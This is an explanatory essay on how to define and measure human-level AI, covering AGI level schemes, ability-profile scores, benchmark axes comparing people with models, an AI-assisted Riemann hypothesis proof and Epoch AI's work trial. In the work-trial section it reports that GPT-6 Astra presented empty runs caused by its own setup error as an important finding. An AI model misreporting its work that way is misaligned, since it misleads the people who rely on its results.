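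Comparing an AI system with a group of people raises further choices. A committee can outperform each of its members by giving every problem to whichever member is best at it. Even within one narrow skill, whether a system counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with. In Epoch AI's tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, GPT-6 Astra was a strong player by most standards but fell well short of the best people. It won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

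### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme that made the comparison group explicit. Shane Legg, who had earlier helped to define universal intelligence, was one of them. Their *Levels of AGI* rated systems by performance and by breadth. The performance levels were:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
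| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

For breadth, a system was narrow if it did one clearly defined kind of task, or general if it handled a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo was a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. ChatGPT was a general system but only at the Emerging level, and the researchers knew of no general system at a higher level.

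Rating performance separately from breadth meant that nobody had to decide whether a superb Go program was more or less intelligent than a mediocre chatbot. But a general system was assigned a level if it reached that level on most tasks, so a system rated Expert overall could still do very badly on a large minority of them. The scheme also didn't settle which tasks to count.

The comparison group also changes with the task. "Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so programmers set the standard for programming and translators set it for translation. Hardly anyone is a competent programmer, translator and accountant at once, so a system that reached the Competent level on most tasks would have a much wider range of skills than almost any single person.

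### Ten abilities from human psychology

Two years later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition excludes physical skills and does not require the combined knowledge of all educated adults.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities below those. One version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and used the rest to define ten abilities for machines.

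Each ability counts for 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
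| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from experience. The tasks for this ability include recalling what someone discussed the day before and following a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week.

These scores are more than a year old and give little information about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but researchers still use them. *A minimal dynamical model*, which appeared in November 2026, took its figures for a leading model from the same table.

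Psychologists settled on this fixed list of abilities before anyone argued about AGI, so a developer can't quietly drop the ones its model lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with this advantage but notes that it doesn't state whether a system has to act without prompting. Psychological theory also doesn't determine how to adapt each test for machines or how much weight to give it, and those choices were made later. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and they expect graders' scores to differ somewhat.

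### How an average hides a zero

Suppose a test gives equal weight to ten abilities. One system gets full marks in nine and zero for storing memories, while another gets 90% in each. Both score 90% overall, but the first would start each working day with no memory of the previous one, and few employers would accept that from a person.

Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and warn that their total "could be misleading". They recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions should count as generally intelligent. Under equal weights, a high score for speed adds as much to the total as the same score for memory.

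The difficulty disappears at exactly 100%, because a system can only average full marks by getting full marks in everything. At that score, the second and fourth meanings of human-level coincide. Below it, the average doesn't show whether the system has reached any particular level in every ability.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. The forgetful system would then score 0%, and the even one would still score 90%. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0% as well, which hides the large improvement between them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead combines a range of means, from the plain average to ones that fall sharply when any score is low. This lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%, though someone still has to choose the range of means.

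GPT-5's memory score of zero is also disputable. Developers can compensate for poor memory by giving a model notes or very long inputs, and for unreliable recall by letting it search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that these mask the missing ability. They think long inputs are too expensive and unreliable to replace memory in work that builds up over weeks.

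However, people also use diaries and reference books, and nobody rates them lower for it. A psychologist who wants to know how a model works has good reason to test its memory without such aids. For an employer, it is fairer to test the whole system, including its notes, on a job that lasts several weeks.

### Four axes and nine tiers of people

Researchers can also estimate abilities from benchmark scores instead of choosing them in advance. In September 2026, researchers published an extension of the ECI that estimates a few abilities this way and places people on the same scales as models. They entered each of nine tiers of people as another test-taker. The tiers include average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, top performers and committees of experts.

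A single scale of capability doesn't work when it includes both people and AI models. Under the ECI's formula, whoever has the higher capability has the higher expected score on every benchmark. But most people score almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, the graduate science test, while many models do the opposite. One number can't rank those models above people on GPQA and below them on ARC-AGI. To put people and models on one scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

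The main version gives every test-taker four abilities and every benchmark four positive loadings, one for each ability. It predicted held-out scores much better than a version with a single ability did. Each ability is named after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, a visual physics test | Probably above average people, below domain experts |
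| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above all nine tiers |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, software engineering | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and science quizzes | Below people, but based on old models |

The last row is not evidence of a human lead today, because nobody had run the tests that define this axis on leading models.

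On a test of hazardous knowledge in chemistry, domain experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But every model since 2023 ranks above people on the science axis, including models that were nowhere near able to do a scientist's job. The researchers think these benchmarks mostly reward breadth of recall, which is a reasonable reading because a chemist knows one branch of the subject well, while a model has read something about all of them.

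The index is based on little data, since only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore required the calculation to rate domain experts at least as high as skilled generalists in every ability, and committees at least as high as their members. They did not rank top performers against committees, so even the human tiers are only partially ordered. They also assumed that a new model would usually improve on the previous one in its family.

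With these assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes, but four of them placed the human tiers differently. The best models had probably passed average people in fluid intelligence in six runs, but not in the other four. On the agentic axis, models were close to passing every tier in those four runs. Both groups of runs fitted the scores about equally well, so we can't tell from the data where people belong on these two axes.

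The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, the assumption critics of the AGI score reject. The researchers tried a version in which a task requires all the abilities at once, but the calculation didn't converge on an answer.

Their forecasts may already be too slow. They expected models to match domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027, but GPT-6 Astra already scores close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series that helps define that axis.

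### A proof and a work trial

Two results published three days apart in November 2026 would support opposite headlines about human-level AI.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

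On 17 November Epoch AI published the work trial mentioned in the first section. Hong found that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

In an earlier round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

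In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch graded AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. If a model met all the requirements for a task, Epoch could safely automate that task. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the unmet requirements may be the hardest. Epoch would have rejected or revised the models' work on every task.

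The mistakes were often failures of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty runs as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

The two results are compatible because they concern different abilities under different conditions. Alpöge guided Claude for part of the work, while Epoch's models had no help. One correct proof is enough, even after many failed attempts, whereas an employer needs acceptable work nearly every time. Lean can check each step of a proof, but no program can check whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running. Hong and colleagues found that models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis.

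Epoch's trial is also harder to pass than it may appear. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. That makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but if Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, models will keep failing the trial even as they take over more of the work. To judge whether a model is human-level, we would also need to know how a new employee would score with one attempt and no colleague to ask.

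Fable 5.2 shows a similar split within a single project. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It researched 35 major works, built a website and checked its claims against the sources, work he thinks would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was childish. Fable noticed neither problem until he pointed it out, and then corrected each one in minutes.

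Paid freelance work tests the third meaning more directly. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI system's work with a paid professional's work on the same project, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. In July 2026 Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best system had managed 2.5% when the index began. Despite this fast progress, Fable 5 still fell far short of matching professionals on most projects. Newer models may do considerably better.

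### Does one verdict mean anything?

One response is to stop asking whether AI has reached human level. Fable 5.2 and a competent Epoch researcher are probably incomparable, since the researcher has better judgment about experiments and Fable knows far more mathematics. Saying that one has reached the other's level then depends more on how the speaker weights these abilities than on the system itself. Mollick defines AGI as "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Someone who counted only unsupervised work, or included dealing with people, could reasonably disagree without disputing any of his observations.

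A vague label can also have financial consequences. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. A profit test is clearer in a contract than "human-level" alone, but it measures profit rather than ability.

The opposite response is that the ambiguity will resolve itself. If a system is at least as good as a person at everything, it has at least as high an average score under any positive weights, is at least as good at all paid work, and reaches every level that the person reaches. It therefore matches or exceeds that person under all four meanings. Once a system is at least as good as nearly everyone at everything, calling it human-level would be harmless as a description, and arguing about the definition would be pointless.

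The logic is sound, but the condition is very hard to meet. With the ten abilities that correlate at 0.5 among people, a system at the 90th percentile in every one would dominate only about 60% of people, because the other 40% are in the top tenth in at least one. At the 99th percentile in every ability, it would dominate about 93%. A single weakness can lower the share much further. If a system beat everyone in nine abilities but only the bottom 5% in the tenth, it could dominate at most 5% of people.

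The declaration that an AI system is human-level would therefore come late. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure or carry out AI research without people. None of these systems would need good judgment about charts. GPT-6.2 Astra missed Epoch's standard for an employee in the same month that OpenAI released it with a Critical rating for cyberattacks.
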